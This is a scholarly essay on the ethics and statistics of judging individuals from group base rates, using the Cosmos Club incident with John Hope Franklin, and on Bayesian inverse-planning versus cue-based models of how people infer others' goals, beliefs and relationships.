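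The way the questions present the two people probably matters too. In the hospital task, each participant estimated a probability for one surgeon and never had to compare a man with a woman who had done the same thing, whereas Person X makes that comparison. Seeing both statements together in the Linda problem helped some people notice a rule of probability, while seeing both people together here brings to mind a rule of fairness, which most people follow. Whether they should follow it is a separate question from whether their probabilities are correct.

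## The Cosmos Club mistake: when group statistics justify a belief about one person

The man and woman in the surgery experiments were imaginary, but a stranger misjudged the historian John Hope Franklin in real life. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1995, Franklin gave a dinner for friends at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington. He was 80 and had become the club's first Black member in 1962. As he walked through the building, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat.

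In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2011) used the incident to raise a problem about statistics and race. Gendler wrote that the woman had clearly made some sort of error, but apparently had not ignored base rates. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black and very few of its members were, so a Black man in the lobby was much more likely to be an attendant than a member.

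Franklin's own account complicates this. In the passage Gendler quotes from his 2005 autobiography, he says he told the woman to try a uniformed attendant, "and all of the club attendants were in uniform". Ayee (2015), in *ABC's of John Hope Franklin*, a Duke University library post, gives the same reply. Another excerpt from the autobiography, on History News Network's *History Doyen* page, mentions the incident in half a sentence and calls the woman a guest. All of this comes from Franklin, but he was a careful witness and had no obvious reason to invent the uniforms.

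### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't think without sorting things and people into categories, and they learn what tends to go with each category.
2. In a racially unequal society, some of what they learn about racial groups is true.
3. Someone who avoids learning these facts, or refuses to use them, neglects base rates and judges less accurately.
4. Someone who does learn them has the associations come to mind automatically, even while rejecting what they imply. Keeping them in check takes mental effort.
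5. So everyone in such a society pays one cost or the other.

For the third step, Gendler cites experiments by Tetlock and colleagues on forbidden base rates. Participants mostly accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods, until they learned that the risk was linked to the neighbourhoods' racial mix. Many, especially liberals, then rejected the figures.

One of her examples for the fourth step is a series of studies by Jennifer Richeson. White students talked to either a Black or a white member of the laboratory staff, then did the Stroop task, naming the colour a word is printed in while ignoring its meaning. They did worse after talking to a Black person, particularly if they had strong negative associations with Black people on the Implicit Association Test. Richeson proposed that controlling these associations had used up mental resources. Psychologists have since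 had trouble reproducing this kind of depletion in large studies, so the evidence is weaker than it looked in 2011.

Philosophers have also disputed the step from learning harmful associations to reasoning worse because of them. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people don't activate everything they have learned, and can arrange their surroundings so that the harmful associations don't come up. The third step also has a gap, because an insurer can know the figures and decide, for reasons of justice, not to base premiums on them. Gendler allows for this, and it isn't base-rate neglect, because the insurer still has the right probabilities.

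But Gendler also makes a stronger claim, that racial inequality seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". Basu's *The Specter of Normative Conflict* reports Jennifer Saul's objection that this claim makes opponents of racism look irrational and so helps the other side. That is a reason to be careful about making the claim, but it doesn't show that it is false. The Cosmos Club case supports the claim only if the woman's guess was a good one.

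### What the uniforms do to the odds

Suppose that 20 Black people are in the club that evening, 18 of them attendants and 2 of them members or guests. The prior odds that a Black man there is an attendant are then 9 to 1. Suppose too that every male member and guest wears a suit. The posterior odds depend on how often attendants wear one:

$$\frac{P(\text{attendant}\mid\text{suit})}{P(\text{member or guest}\mid\text{suit})}=\frac{18}{2}\times\frac{P(\text{suit}\mid\text{attendant})}{1}$$

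| Share of attendants in suits | Odds that a Black man in a suit is an attendant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 9 to 100 | 8% |
| 20% | 9 to 5 | 64% |
| 100% | 9 to 1 | 90% |

If the uniform rule had no exceptions, Franklin's suit showed that he was not an attendant, whatever the base rate. If one attendant in a hundred was out of uniform, perhaps because he had just arrived for work, the base rate still mattered, but the suit easily outweighed it. Gendler suggests that Black members may have been so rare that it was rational to take Franklin for an employee despite his suit. If 1% of attendants wore suits, this would require more than 100 Black attendants for every Black member or guest. The real ratio in 1995 is unclear. In a 2007 talk, published by the club as Franklin (2010), *Desegregating the Cosmos Club*, Franklin said he had no idea how many Black members there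 were but knew that many had joined since 1962.

The woman might not have known the rule. A visitor who thought that a fifth of the attendants wore suits (the third row of the table) could reasonably have thought Franklin was probably an attendant. But anyone who had noticed the staff's uniforms should have concluded that he probably wasn't. If she had noticed them, her mistake was a statistical error as well as an insult. It looks more like pattern matching than probabilistic inference, in that a Black man at the club resembled her idea of an attendant and she didn't take his clothes into account.

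Gendler shows that her readers are prone to something similar. She introduces Franklin as the author of *From Slavery to Freedom*, without mentioning his race, and bets that most readers will assume he is Black. He was, but readers may have assumed it for a bad reason. As far as Gendler could tell, none of the seven authors on a list of the best books about American slavery was of African descent. A reader who guessed from the title was probably using the representativeness heuristic rather than a base rate.

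### When the numbers do favour the belief

In Basu's version of the story, Agnes and Esther belong to a club where staff and guests dress alike, the men in tuxedos and the women in dresses. All the staff are Black, and only a few members are. Agnes sees a well-dressed Black man standing to one side and tells Esther that he is a staff member who can take their coat check. This case is the last row of the table above, where the invented numbers make the man 90% likely to be an attendant.

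One response is that there is nothing wrong with Agnes's belief, and that only acting on it could be wrong. Say that handing her ticket to the right man saves Agnes one unit of trouble, and that handing it to a member costs him *h* units of humiliation. Acting on the belief does more good than harm on average only if

$$0.9\times 1>0.1\times h,\quad\text{that is, if } h<9$$

If the insult is more than nine times as bad as a short search for someone else, Agnes should search, even though her estimate is still 90%.

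The insult is also worse than a single case suggests, because the mistakes fall only on Black members and guests. A rule of treating Black people in the lobby as staff is right about 18 people out of 20, but it is wrong about the other two, who are members or guests, every time they come. Franklin recalled that a white person in a New York hotel had ordered him to act as a porter when he was 60, twenty years before the evening at the Cosmos Club.

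Some philosophers think even mistaken beliefs of this kind can be justified. According to McKenna's review of Endre Begby's 2021 book *Prejudice*, Begby argues that prejudiced beliefs are usually false but that the people who hold them may still be justified.

Basu thinks that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. On this view, the man in the tuxedo could fairly complain about what Agnes thought of him even if she had said nothing. People want others to relate to them as they are, but someone who forms beliefs about them the way an astronomer does about planets treats them as objects to observe and predict.

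This idea is hard to state without ruling out too much. Beeghly (2025), in a summary of *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, starts with a photograph of the gay rights activist Barbara Gittings at a protest in the 1960s, with a sign demanding that homosexuals be judged as individuals. Taken literally, the demand would make it wrong to guess anything from a stranger's appearance, including their gender or politics. Beeghly finds that implausible, but thinks the sign contains a truth that philosophers should try to state properly.

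### Do moral stakes raise the standard of evidence?

Basu's own solution is that Agnes doesn't have enough evidence for her belief. Basu compares two men who each ask their wife on a Friday whether the bank opens on Saturdays. Both wives think so. One man has plenty of money in his account, but the other must deposit a cheque before Monday or pay overdraft fees. They have the same evidence, but it seems to be enough for the first man to believe that the bank will be open and not enough for the second. Philosophers call it pragmatic encroachment when practical stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. In moral encroachment, the stakes are moral. Agnes risks wronging someone, so she needs more evidence than she would for a harmless guess.

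Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* describes several versions of the idea. Renee Bolinger distinguishes signals people may rely on, such as an attendant's uniform, from signals that raise the standard, such as race. Sarah Moss thinks people have a duty to keep in mind that someone may differ from the typical member of their group. Basu adds that people should be especially careful with statistics that are a product of racism. For example, the Cosmos Club had no Black members before 1962 and had recently rejected the journalist and diplomat Carl Rowan, so anyone who used the small number of Black members as evidence against Franklin was relying partly on the results of that exclusion.

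Gardiner defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we can say that a yellow bird *probably* died, but not that a yellow bird died. Similarly, Agnes's evidence supports "he is probably staff", and she goes beyond it when she says "there's a staff member". On this view, her mistake is an ordinary one about evidence, and we don't need a moral standard to explain it.

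Courts treat statistics in a similar way. In a standard example that Basu discusses, a bus hits a car at night in a town where one company runs 80% of the buses. A court won't hold that company liable on the percentage alone, but it would listen to an eyewitness who was right less than 80% of the time.

Gardiner also argues that moral encroachment leads to odd combinations of beliefs. Most people have brown eyes, so it seems fine to believe that a person picked at random probably does. The same belief about a random prisoner is even more likely to be true, because racism in the justice system has left brown-eyed people overrepresented in prison. Yet that belief could count as unjustified because its subject is morally sensitive. Similarly, a waiter might believe that his white customers will tip above average but refuse to believe that anyone will tip below average, which may be kind but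 isn't reasonable.

Basu accepts that the view has drawbacks. If beliefs about Black people need more evidence, people may feel that they are "walking on epistemic eggshells" around them and be more relaxed with everyone else, which is another kind of unfairness. Basu replies that moral considerations can also lower the standard of evidence, for example when someone reports a sexual assault and others tend to disbelieve such reports. This makes it hard to say when the standard should rise and when it should fall.

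Much of this disagreement is about when someone may believe something outright, not just think it probable. Bayes' rule doesn't deal with outright belief. It gives Agnes a probability of 90%, and she can accept that figure while agreeing with Basu that she shouldn't conclude that the man is staff. Moss extends the moral standard to beliefs about what is probable, but Bolinger and Mark Schroeder, another defender of moral encroachment, discuss the extension without endorsing it. The extension is harder to defend because Agnes would have to avoid saying "probably staff" about someone in a group where 18 of 20 people are staff.

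### Which group, and what stays fixed?

Gardiner cites Jessie Munton, who argues that people can be right about a statistic but wrong about where it applies. Suppose a waiter reads that Black customers tip less on average. Suppose also that customers with high incomes tip 20% and those with low incomes tip 15%, whatever their race, and that 60% of white customers and 30% of Black customers have high incomes. White customers then tip 18% on average and Black customers 16.5%. But in an expensive restaurant where every customer has a high income, there is no difference. If the waiter knows a customer's income, knowing their race doesn't help predict the tip.

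This explains what is wrong with many everyday uses of group statistics, including some that look respectable. It doesn't explain what is wrong with Agnes's belief if she knows exactly which club, staff and evening her figures describe. Puddifoot argues more broadly in *Stereotyping* that whether an act of stereotyping makes a judgement more accurate depends on several features of the act, so it isn't enough for the stereotype to match reality.

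Another difficulty is that everybody belongs to many groups, each with its own base rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose the imaginary club has 2 white attendants and 98 white members and guests in addition to the 20 Black people. Suppose also that half the members and guests are over 75, but only one attendant is.

| Group | Attendants | Everyone in the group | Share who are attendants |
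|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the club | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| Black people | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| People over 75 | 1 | 51 | 2% |

Franklin belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different probability that he is an attendant. Using the narrowest possible group doesn't help, because a precise enough description fits only Franklin. The share of attendants in that group is either 0% or 100%, and we can't tell which without already knowing whether he is an attendant.

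Bayes' rule lets us combine the groups instead of choosing one. Being over 75 is ten times as common among members and guests (50%) as among attendants (5%). If age is equally informative about Black and white people, Franklin's age lowers the odds that he is an attendant from 9:1 to 9:10, a probability of about 47%. So even in a club without uniforms, he would be slightly more likely to be a member or guest than an attendant. Agnes's belief looks well supported partly because we are told only the man's race and clothes. A real observer would nearly always know more, and would have to decide which facts to use.

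### Why people use group statistics

That decision may depend on what people want. Uhlmann, Brescoll and Machery (2010), in *The Motives Underlying Stereotype-Based Discrimination Against Members of Stigmatized Groups*, set aside whether stereotypes are accurate and ask why people use them. By their standard, a judgement is rational only if the person is trying to be accurate. They review evidence that people often have other motives:

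- **Hurt pride.** In a 1997 experiment by Steven Fein and Steven Spencer, people who heard that they had done badly on an intelligence test were more likely to describe a gay man in stereotypical terms. Doing so restored their self-esteem.
- **Justifying inequality.** In a 1990 experiment, people read about two alien species, one made up mostly of city workers and the other mostly of child raisers. The descriptions of their characters didn't differ in relevant ways, but people rated the child raisers as kinder and the workers as more forceful. The effect was stronger when they had to explain why the species did different jobs.

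People who try to be accurate generally rely on stereotypes less. In one study, men chose a partner for a quiz game and stereotyped a woman less if their own results depended on hers. This fits Bayesian reasoning quite well, since someone who wants to be right looks for facts about the individual. Uhlmann and colleagues accept that people trying to be accurate could rely on stereotypes more when they know only a person's group.

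They also surveyed 109 American adults about what they call Bayesian racism, the belief that it is rational to discriminate against individuals on the basis of racial stereotypes. People who scored higher on it felt more negative towards Black Americans (a correlation of −0.45) and more strongly supported social hierarchy (0.55). They were slightly *less* favourable to using statistics in decisions (−0.19), although enthusiasm for base rates should have made them more favourable.

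In a second survey, 86% of Ivy League students opposed letting employers and graduate schools take account of grade inflation at elite universities, which would have put the students at a disadvantage. Students who endorsed Bayesian racism were no more willing to accept this than the others (0.05).

These correlations are good evidence that many people who appeal to base rates aren't applying a general principle, but they are only correlations, and the first sample was small. Some survey items also concern policy, such as whether police should focus on particular ethnic groups, and a person can think a statistic is accurate without wanting the police to use it. A bad motive doesn't make a probability wrong. If Agnes's estimate is 90% because she looks down on Black people, the statistics still support that estimate. Her motive matters more for what she would do next, such as whether she would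 notice the man's age or change her mind when he spoke.

In her 2025 book, Beeghly concludes that no single fault explains every wrongful stereotype, according to Puddifoot's (2026) *Book Review*. She considers prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality, limits on freedom and the failure to treat people as individuals, and finds that these tend to occur together but that none is present in every case. Beeghly defines stereotyping broadly, as judging a person by group membership, and thinks that it isn't always wrong. To identify the wrongful cases, she relies heavily on the experience of people who have been stereotyped.

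Franklin's case fits this approach well, since the woman's order was disrespectful and false, and it repeated something that had happened to him before. Puddifoot criticizes the approach mainly for offering no way to settle disputes, because one side can deny that a stereotype is disrespectful or say that its benefits matter more. Agnes would be a hard case if she kept her 90% estimate to herself, because someone who thinks an accurate, unspoken estimate disrespects nobody could accept everything on Beeghly's list and still see nothing wrong with hers.

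## Reading goals from movement

People also guess what strangers want by watching them move. Someone who opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns around was probably looking for something that wasn't there. There are again two explanations of how people work this out. In inverse planning, the observer asks which goals and beliefs would have made the movement sensible. In a cue-based model, the observer goes straight from visible features to a judgement, such as "she wants what she is walking towards". Researchers have turned both explanations into programs, so they can run them on the same animations and compare the results with people's answers.

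### A walk past the food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

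People concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. They concluded this even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation and he can't have been walking towards it.

Inverse planning explains the answer with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal, belief}\mid\text{action})\propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal, belief})\times P(\text{goal, belief})$$

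The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for every combination of goal and belief, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The first term is a theory of planning, which gives the probability that a person with a given goal and belief would act this way.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works for the student. Suppose he checks the far spot 90% of the time if he expects a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one, and 10% of the time otherwise. After finding the Lebanese truck, he turns back 90% of the time if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, and 10% of the time otherwise. There are six ways to rank the trucks and three things he could expect in the far spot, which makes 18 combinations. If all of them are equally likely at the start, the score of each is the chance that he would check the far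 spot multiplied by the chance that he would then turn back.

| His ranking, best first | Expected Lebanese | Expected Mexican | Expected nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
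| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The scores add up to 2.02, so the combination that scored 0.81 has a probability of 40%. Adding up the rows gives a 58% chance that Mexican is his favourite, against 27% for Korean and 15% for Lebanese. The chance that he expected the Mexican truck is also 58%. Before he turned back, Mexican and Lebanese were at 45% each, because going round the building makes just as much sense for someone who hopes for Lebanese food.

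In the study's model, the student holds each belief with some degree of confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule when something comes into view. Each truck has a value to him, and each step he takes subtracts a small amount from his total. He usually takes the action with the highest expected value, and a single number, fitted to people's ratings, sets how reliably he does so.

### How well the model fits

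Sixteen people watched the animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first expected to find. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 animations and compared the average ratings with the model's output. They also tested two versions of the model that each lacked a part, and a cue-based model that used the direction of the student's movement and had ten weights fitted to the ratings. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a person's path and inferred where three food carts must be. The table shows how closely each model's output correlated with people's answers.

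| Model | What he wants | What he believes | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cue-based | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cart experiment requires a longer chain of reasoning. Participants knew that the person they were judging liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. In one example he looks into the north hall, walks to the west hall, and returns to the north hall to eat. Most participants correctly concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. If C had been in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east, so A must have been in the west and closed.

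The cue-based model did as well as inverse planning on beliefs in the first experiment. Someone who walks to the far spot probably expects something good there, and that rule alone predicts people's belief ratings fairly well. Baker and colleagues object that the cue-based model's predictions fell into two clusters, with little variation within either. But their own model captured less detail in people's desire ratings than 0.91 suggests. The animations fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and turns back", and desire ratings hardly varied within a type. After controlling for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07). For beliefs, the corresponding correlation was higher (0.28).

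The model also passes only part of the amount test. Baker and colleagues gave all the combinations of desire and belief roughly equal prior probability, so they couldn't choose a prior to fit the answers. But they didn't ask participants for their own priors or vary how common a preference was. The study therefore shows that people are sensitive to how well a goal explains a path, but it doesn't test whether they use base rates. It also compares the model with average ratings, which can hide large individual errors.

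Baker and colleagues present their theory at Marr's computational level and don't claim that people run through every combination of belief and desire. They suggest that people might guess the desires first and then work out the beliefs. The theory requires observers to expect people to plan well, whether or not people do, and Baker and colleagues think observers may overestimate how well people plan.

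### Friend or foe, from motion and contact

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and they readily described it as a story about characters with motives. *PHASE* (2021) introduced 500 computer-generated animations in this style. In each, two shapes move around a space with walls, four coloured landmarks and two objects that they can push or carry. A simulator gives each shape a goal, such as taking the blue object to the green landmark or hindering the other shape, and computes how it would move.

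In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) asked 308 people whether the shapes in each animation were friendly, neutral or adversarial. People often saw relationships that weren't in the simulation. The shapes had no social goal in 296 of the animations, but the most common answer for 200 of these was "friendly" or "adversarial". Two shapes look as if they are cooperating when each independently has the goal of getting the blue object onto the green landmark.

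Malik and Isik then trained a neural network to predict the most common human answer. The network receives no information about goals or beliefs, and it works in steps:

1. It turns each frame into a graph, in which every shape and object is a node. A node carries the item's position, speed, angle and size, and whether it is a shape or an object.
2. It links two nodes if the items are touching.
3. For each link, it combines the features of the two items with the positions of the walls and landmarks.
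4. It adds the result to a running memory of the earlier frames.
5. After the last frame, it uses the memory to choose "friendly", "neutral" or "adversarial".

Malik and Isik trained their graph network on 300 animations and tested it on 100 others, using ten different splits. Its judgments matched people's almost as often as people agreed with each other. It did significantly better than an inverse-planning program, which proposes possible goals for the shapes, simulates the movements that would follow and compares them with the animation. A similar network without the graph did worse, even when it received a list of which items were touching.

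Removing the links between shapes and objects made the network less accurate, even when the links between the two shapes remained. This makes sense for helping and hindering, because two shapes that carry a ball together may never touch each other, and the evidence that they are cooperating is what each does to the ball.

So a cue-based model can match people's judgements of a relationship very well, and earlier cue-based models may have failed only because their cues were too simple. But the network had some advantage in this comparison because, unlike the inverse-planning program, it had learned from human answers to similar animations. The inverse-planning program was more accurate on another 100 animations with layouts and goals that were missing from the training set. That program also needed thousands of times as much computing power.

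Malik and Isik also looked at whether the two programs succeed for the same reasons. For every pair of animations, they measured how differently people judged the two and how differently each program did. On the standard animations, the network's differences correlated with people's at 0.47, and inverse planning's at 0.25. On the new layouts, both correlations were 0.51. Each program still explained part of the human pattern after they controlled for the other, so each accounts for something in people's judgments that the other misses.

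The network can also handle real footage, unlike the inverse-planning program, which needs a simulator of the scene. A version of the network with links for who was looking at whom recognised types of shared gaze in YouTube clips better than the networks without a graph, but still far less well than people.

### The rematch in 2026

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with the same set of animations in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They asked 200 people to choose each shape's goal from a list of 36, and to choose the relationship between the shapes, in 100 test animations. People's choices matched the simulator's settings for the goal 78% of the time and for the relationship 89% of the time.

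An inverse-planning model that includes the physics of the scene correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations were below 0.6 for all three alternatives: a retrained version of Malik and Isik's network, Gemini 2.5 Pro (a general-purpose 2025 model that Google has since replaced), and an inverse-planning model without physics, which uses only facts such as "the red shape is touching the ball".

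The network failed most clearly when the two shapes wanted the same object in different places. Both shapes hold on to the object and move about together, which looks a lot like carrying it. The network got the relationship wrong in every one of these animations, often mistaking it for cooperation, while the inverse-planning model got it right in 91%. The percentages suggest there were only about 11 such animations, but the mistake is informative because it's what we would expect from a program that has learned to associate shared contact with friendliness. Inverse planning also had trouble here. It identified the shapes' goals only 59% of the time, against 76% for people, and often mistook a shape that wanted the ball for one that wanted to hinder its opponent.

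The 2023 and 2026 comparisons disagree for at least three reasons.

The network learned from people's answers in 2023 but from the simulator's labels in 2026, when it had to learn goals as well as relationships. The dataset reserves 320 animations for training, which gives 640 goal labels, or only about 18 examples of each of the 36 goals. The switch probably matters less for relationships, since people mostly agreed with the simulator's labels for those.

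In 2023, the network beat inverse planning on animations with familiar layouts, but inverse planning did better on new layouts. In the 2026 test set, 80% of the layouts were new.

The main measure in 2023 was how often a program gave the most common human answer out of three. In 2026 it was the correlation with the percentage of people who gave each answer, including all 36 goals for each shape. The goals account for 7,200 of these percentages, most of them close to zero because few people choose any particular wrong goal. A program therefore scores well mainly by giving high probability to the goal that most people chose, which the network was never designed to do.

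The results therefore conflict less than the headline claims suggest. Learned cues are enough when the scenes are familiar and the question is broad, but inverse planning does better when the scenes are unfamiliar and the question is exactly what someone wants. Ying and colleagues didn't use their new measure for relationships to test the original network, which was trained on human answers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from retraining.

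Inverse planning had a large advantage in both studies. It used the same kind of simulator that produced the animations, so one of its hypotheses was nearly always close to the truth. This matters less if the simulated shapes behave as people would, and there is some evidence that they do. When three people controlled the shapes by hand, viewers rated the results 4.06 out of 5 for how humanlike they were, compared with 3.98 for the simulator's versions. Still, people aren't given a simulator of the real strangers they judge, and a model's success with the right simulator built in doesn't show that people have one too.

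### Both models in the same brain areas

If people use both methods, each might rely on different parts of the brain. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* by scanning 25 people while they watched 50 of the animations. The researchers expected the network to match activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), an area that responds to the sight of people interacting, and inverse planning to match activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), which is active when people think about what others believe.

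They registered this prediction in advance, and it was wrong. Both models matched both areas in the right half of the brain, and in each area each model explained something the other did not. This held after they removed the small region where the two areas overlap. A network without the graph matched an area that processes motion but neither of the social areas.

The timing was more suggestive. Malik and colleagues divided each ten-second animation into five parts. The match with the network rose early and then fell, whereas the match with inverse planning grew steadily. This fits the idea that people start with a quick impression and reason about goals later. But the analysis was exploratory, and the difference in timing was statistically significant only in the pSTS. The pattern could also arise because the shapes' goals only become clear towards the end of an animation, however the brain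 works them out.

The study has other limits as a test of process. Malik and colleagues chose the 50 animations so that the two models would disagree with each other and both agree with people. This is a sensible way to tell the models apart, but it could exaggerate how much each contributes in ordinary scenes. Brain scans of this type are also too slow to show whether an area does both kinds of computation or receives the results of one from elsewhere.

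Inverse planning's final probabilities for "friendly", "neutral" and "adversarial" matched the brain data. The match was significantly worse when Malik and colleagues instead used the distances between the simulated and real movements, which are closer to the model's inner workings. They conclude that the distances were probably a poor way to represent the model. Another possible explanation, which the data can't rule out, is that the brain reaches similar answers without simulating anything.

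### Sharing a burrito

Researchers have also extended inverse planning from single walkers to couples and colleagues. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments in which 1,554 people read short stories about everyday situations. For example, two people at a food truck might leave without eating, get a knife and divide a burrito, or take bites from the same burrito. Participants judged how much the two wanted the food, how hard it would have been to get a knife, or how close their relationship was.

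The model adds a social cost to the physical one. An action costs effort, and it also causes discomfort:

$$\text{discomfort}=\text{risk}\times(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here *I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 for formal to 1 for very close, and *risk* is how much the action exposes the two people to each other. The constant γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows.

Suppose sharing bites has a risk of 10 and γ is 1. The discomfort is then 8 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2 and 1 for close friends with an intimacy of 0.9. If fetching a knife takes 2 units of effort, the colleagues will fetch it and the friends won't, so biting from the same burrito is good evidence of friendship. If the nearest knife is a long walk away and fetching it takes 10 units, the colleagues will share bites too, and sharing is very weak evidence of friendship.

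The judgements followed this pattern. People thought a relationship was closer when the two shared bites, but less so when they were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. Across the experiments, the model's output correlated with the average judgements at about 0.99. A cue-based model, in which sharing food signals closeness, predicted the direction of the effect but not the influence of hunger or distance. An inverse-planning model without the discomfort term couldn't infer relationships at all.

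These correlations are for averages over many stories and people, which removes much of the noise. The cue-based model was also very simple. It did not include hunger or the distance to a knife, although participants read about both. A network trained on people's answers, with those details as inputs, might do much better. But the settings Chen and colleagues estimated from the food stories also predicted judgements about sharing a bed, a hairbrush or a secret (0.98), which is harder for a cue-based account to match.

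The model isn't pure probabilistic inference either. What an action reveals depends on what else the person could have done, and in 2017 the possible paths came from a map. Chen and colleagues used a language model to suggest the alternatives in each story and score each one for effort, risk and how well it satisfied the goal. The probabilistic part then weighed only this short list. The researchers don't claim that people come up with alternatives the way a language model does, but a short list would let a human mind do inverse planning with much less computation.

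### Stages, alternatives or effort?

People may also save effort by leaving out part of the inference. *Belief Neglect*, a preprint by Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman, reports that people ignored another person's beliefs when they could predict that person's actions without them. This seemed to be the default, as participants took beliefs into account only after practising on a task that required it.

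This habit of ignoring beliefs is usually harmless. If the student's favourite truck is in plain view, he knows where it is, and an observer can predict his path from his taste in food alone. His beliefs matter only when they might differ from the facts, for instance when a building blocks his view. In Baker and colleagues' study, a tutorial explained what the student could see, the animations marked his field of view, and participants were asked what he believed. The food-truck results therefore show that people can reason about beliefs when prompted, and the belief-neglect results suggest that they often don't do so unprompted.

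This makes it hard to treat inverse planning and cue-based judgement as rival theories of everything people do. They may be stages, with reasoning about goals refining a quick first impression. The timing of brain activity is weak evidence for this, and the programs already work this way. Ying and colleagues' inverse-planning model uses cues, namely what each shape has reached or is approaching, to make a handful of initial guesses about goals. It then improves those guesses by simulation, without considering every combination of goals.

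Combining the two can also help machines. In *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, Fitch and Kvam (2026) trained networks to infer a player's intentions from movement in a continuous control task. The networks did best when given both simple movement statistics and estimates from a model of how motives produce movement. This shows that the two sources contain different information, but not that people combine them.

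The other possibility, which can be combined with stages, is that people save effort by relying on cues until the answer matters or the cues run out, and only then ask what the other person might be thinking. Ying and colleagues accept that people probably don't use full simulation to understand a scene at a glance. They suggest that amortized inference, a trained shortcut to the answers that simulation would give, could explain these quick judgements.

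The animations in which two shapes fight over a ball could help separate these ideas. The network mistakes the fight for cooperation, and people with time to think mostly don't. If people begin with the same kind of impression as the network, they should often say "friendly" when they have to answer after a second or two, and change their minds later. If the difference is effort, people should keep making the mistake when nothing depends on the answer, and make it less often when they are paid to be right. If they never make the mistake, even when rushed, either their first impressions use better cues than the network does, or they infer goals faster than the simulations suggest.

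## Teaching a learner whose knowledge must be inferred

A teacher has to guess what a learner doesn't know and choose a hint based on that guess, whereas someone watching a student walk past a food truck only has to guess what the student wants. Sevan Harootonian, a psychologist at Princeton, and colleagues built a game around this problem and gave it first to people and then to language models. They used the same candidate strategies to explain both sets of choices, so they could compare how people and models seem to choose as well as how well they teach.

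The game uses a network of linked circles, each worth some number of points. A learner, which is a program, starts at the top and moves down along the links, collecting points until it reaches the bottom. It knows only some of the links and takes the best route it can find among them. The teacher sees every link and the route the learner took, then reveals one link. The learner plans again with the new link and earns more if the hint was good. Each round brings a new learner, and teachers never find out whether their hints worked.

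### Three kinds of teacher

A made-up network with five links shows how the strategies differ. The top circle leads to A, worth 2 points, and to B, worth 4. The learner can go from A to X (1 point) or Y (4 points), but from B only to Z (5 points). The learner takes the route to X, which earns 3 points in total, while the route to Y would have earned 6 and the route to Z 9.

A Bayesian teacher first works out what the learner doesn't know, by inverse planning. A learner who knew the link from A to Y would have used it, so this one doesn't know it. Nor can it know both links on the way to Z. It may know one of them, the other, or neither. If every set of links was equally likely beforehand, these three possibilities have a probability of 1/3 each. The teacher then works out how many extra points each hint *x* would bring on average:

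$$U(x)=\sum_{K}P(K\mid\text{route})\,\big(V(K\text{ plus }x)-V(K)\big)$$

Here *K* is a set of links the learner might know, and *V(K)* is the number of points on the best route those links allow. Revealing A–Y adds 3 points for certain. Revealing Top–B adds 6 points if the learner already knows B–Z and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 6 × 1/3 = 2 points on average. The same goes for revealing B–Z.

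A heuristic teacher relies on visible features of the network. With the reward heuristic, the teacher adds the points in the two circles that each link joins and reveals the link with the largest sum. With other heuristics, the teacher favors links near the bottom or combines the two features.

A puzzle-solving teacher works out the best route through the network and ignores the learner. One version, used in the table, values each link by the points that a perfect player could still collect by taking it. Another uses the average score of all complete routes that include the link.

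| Link | Bayesian teacher | Reward heuristic | Puzzle-solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top–A | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Top–B | 2 | 4 | **9** |
| A–X | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A–Y | **3** | 6 | 4 |
| B–Z | 2 | **9** | 5 |

Each teacher reveals a different link. The heuristic and the puzzle-solver both point towards the best route in the network, but neither hint helps a learner who doesn't know the other half of that route.

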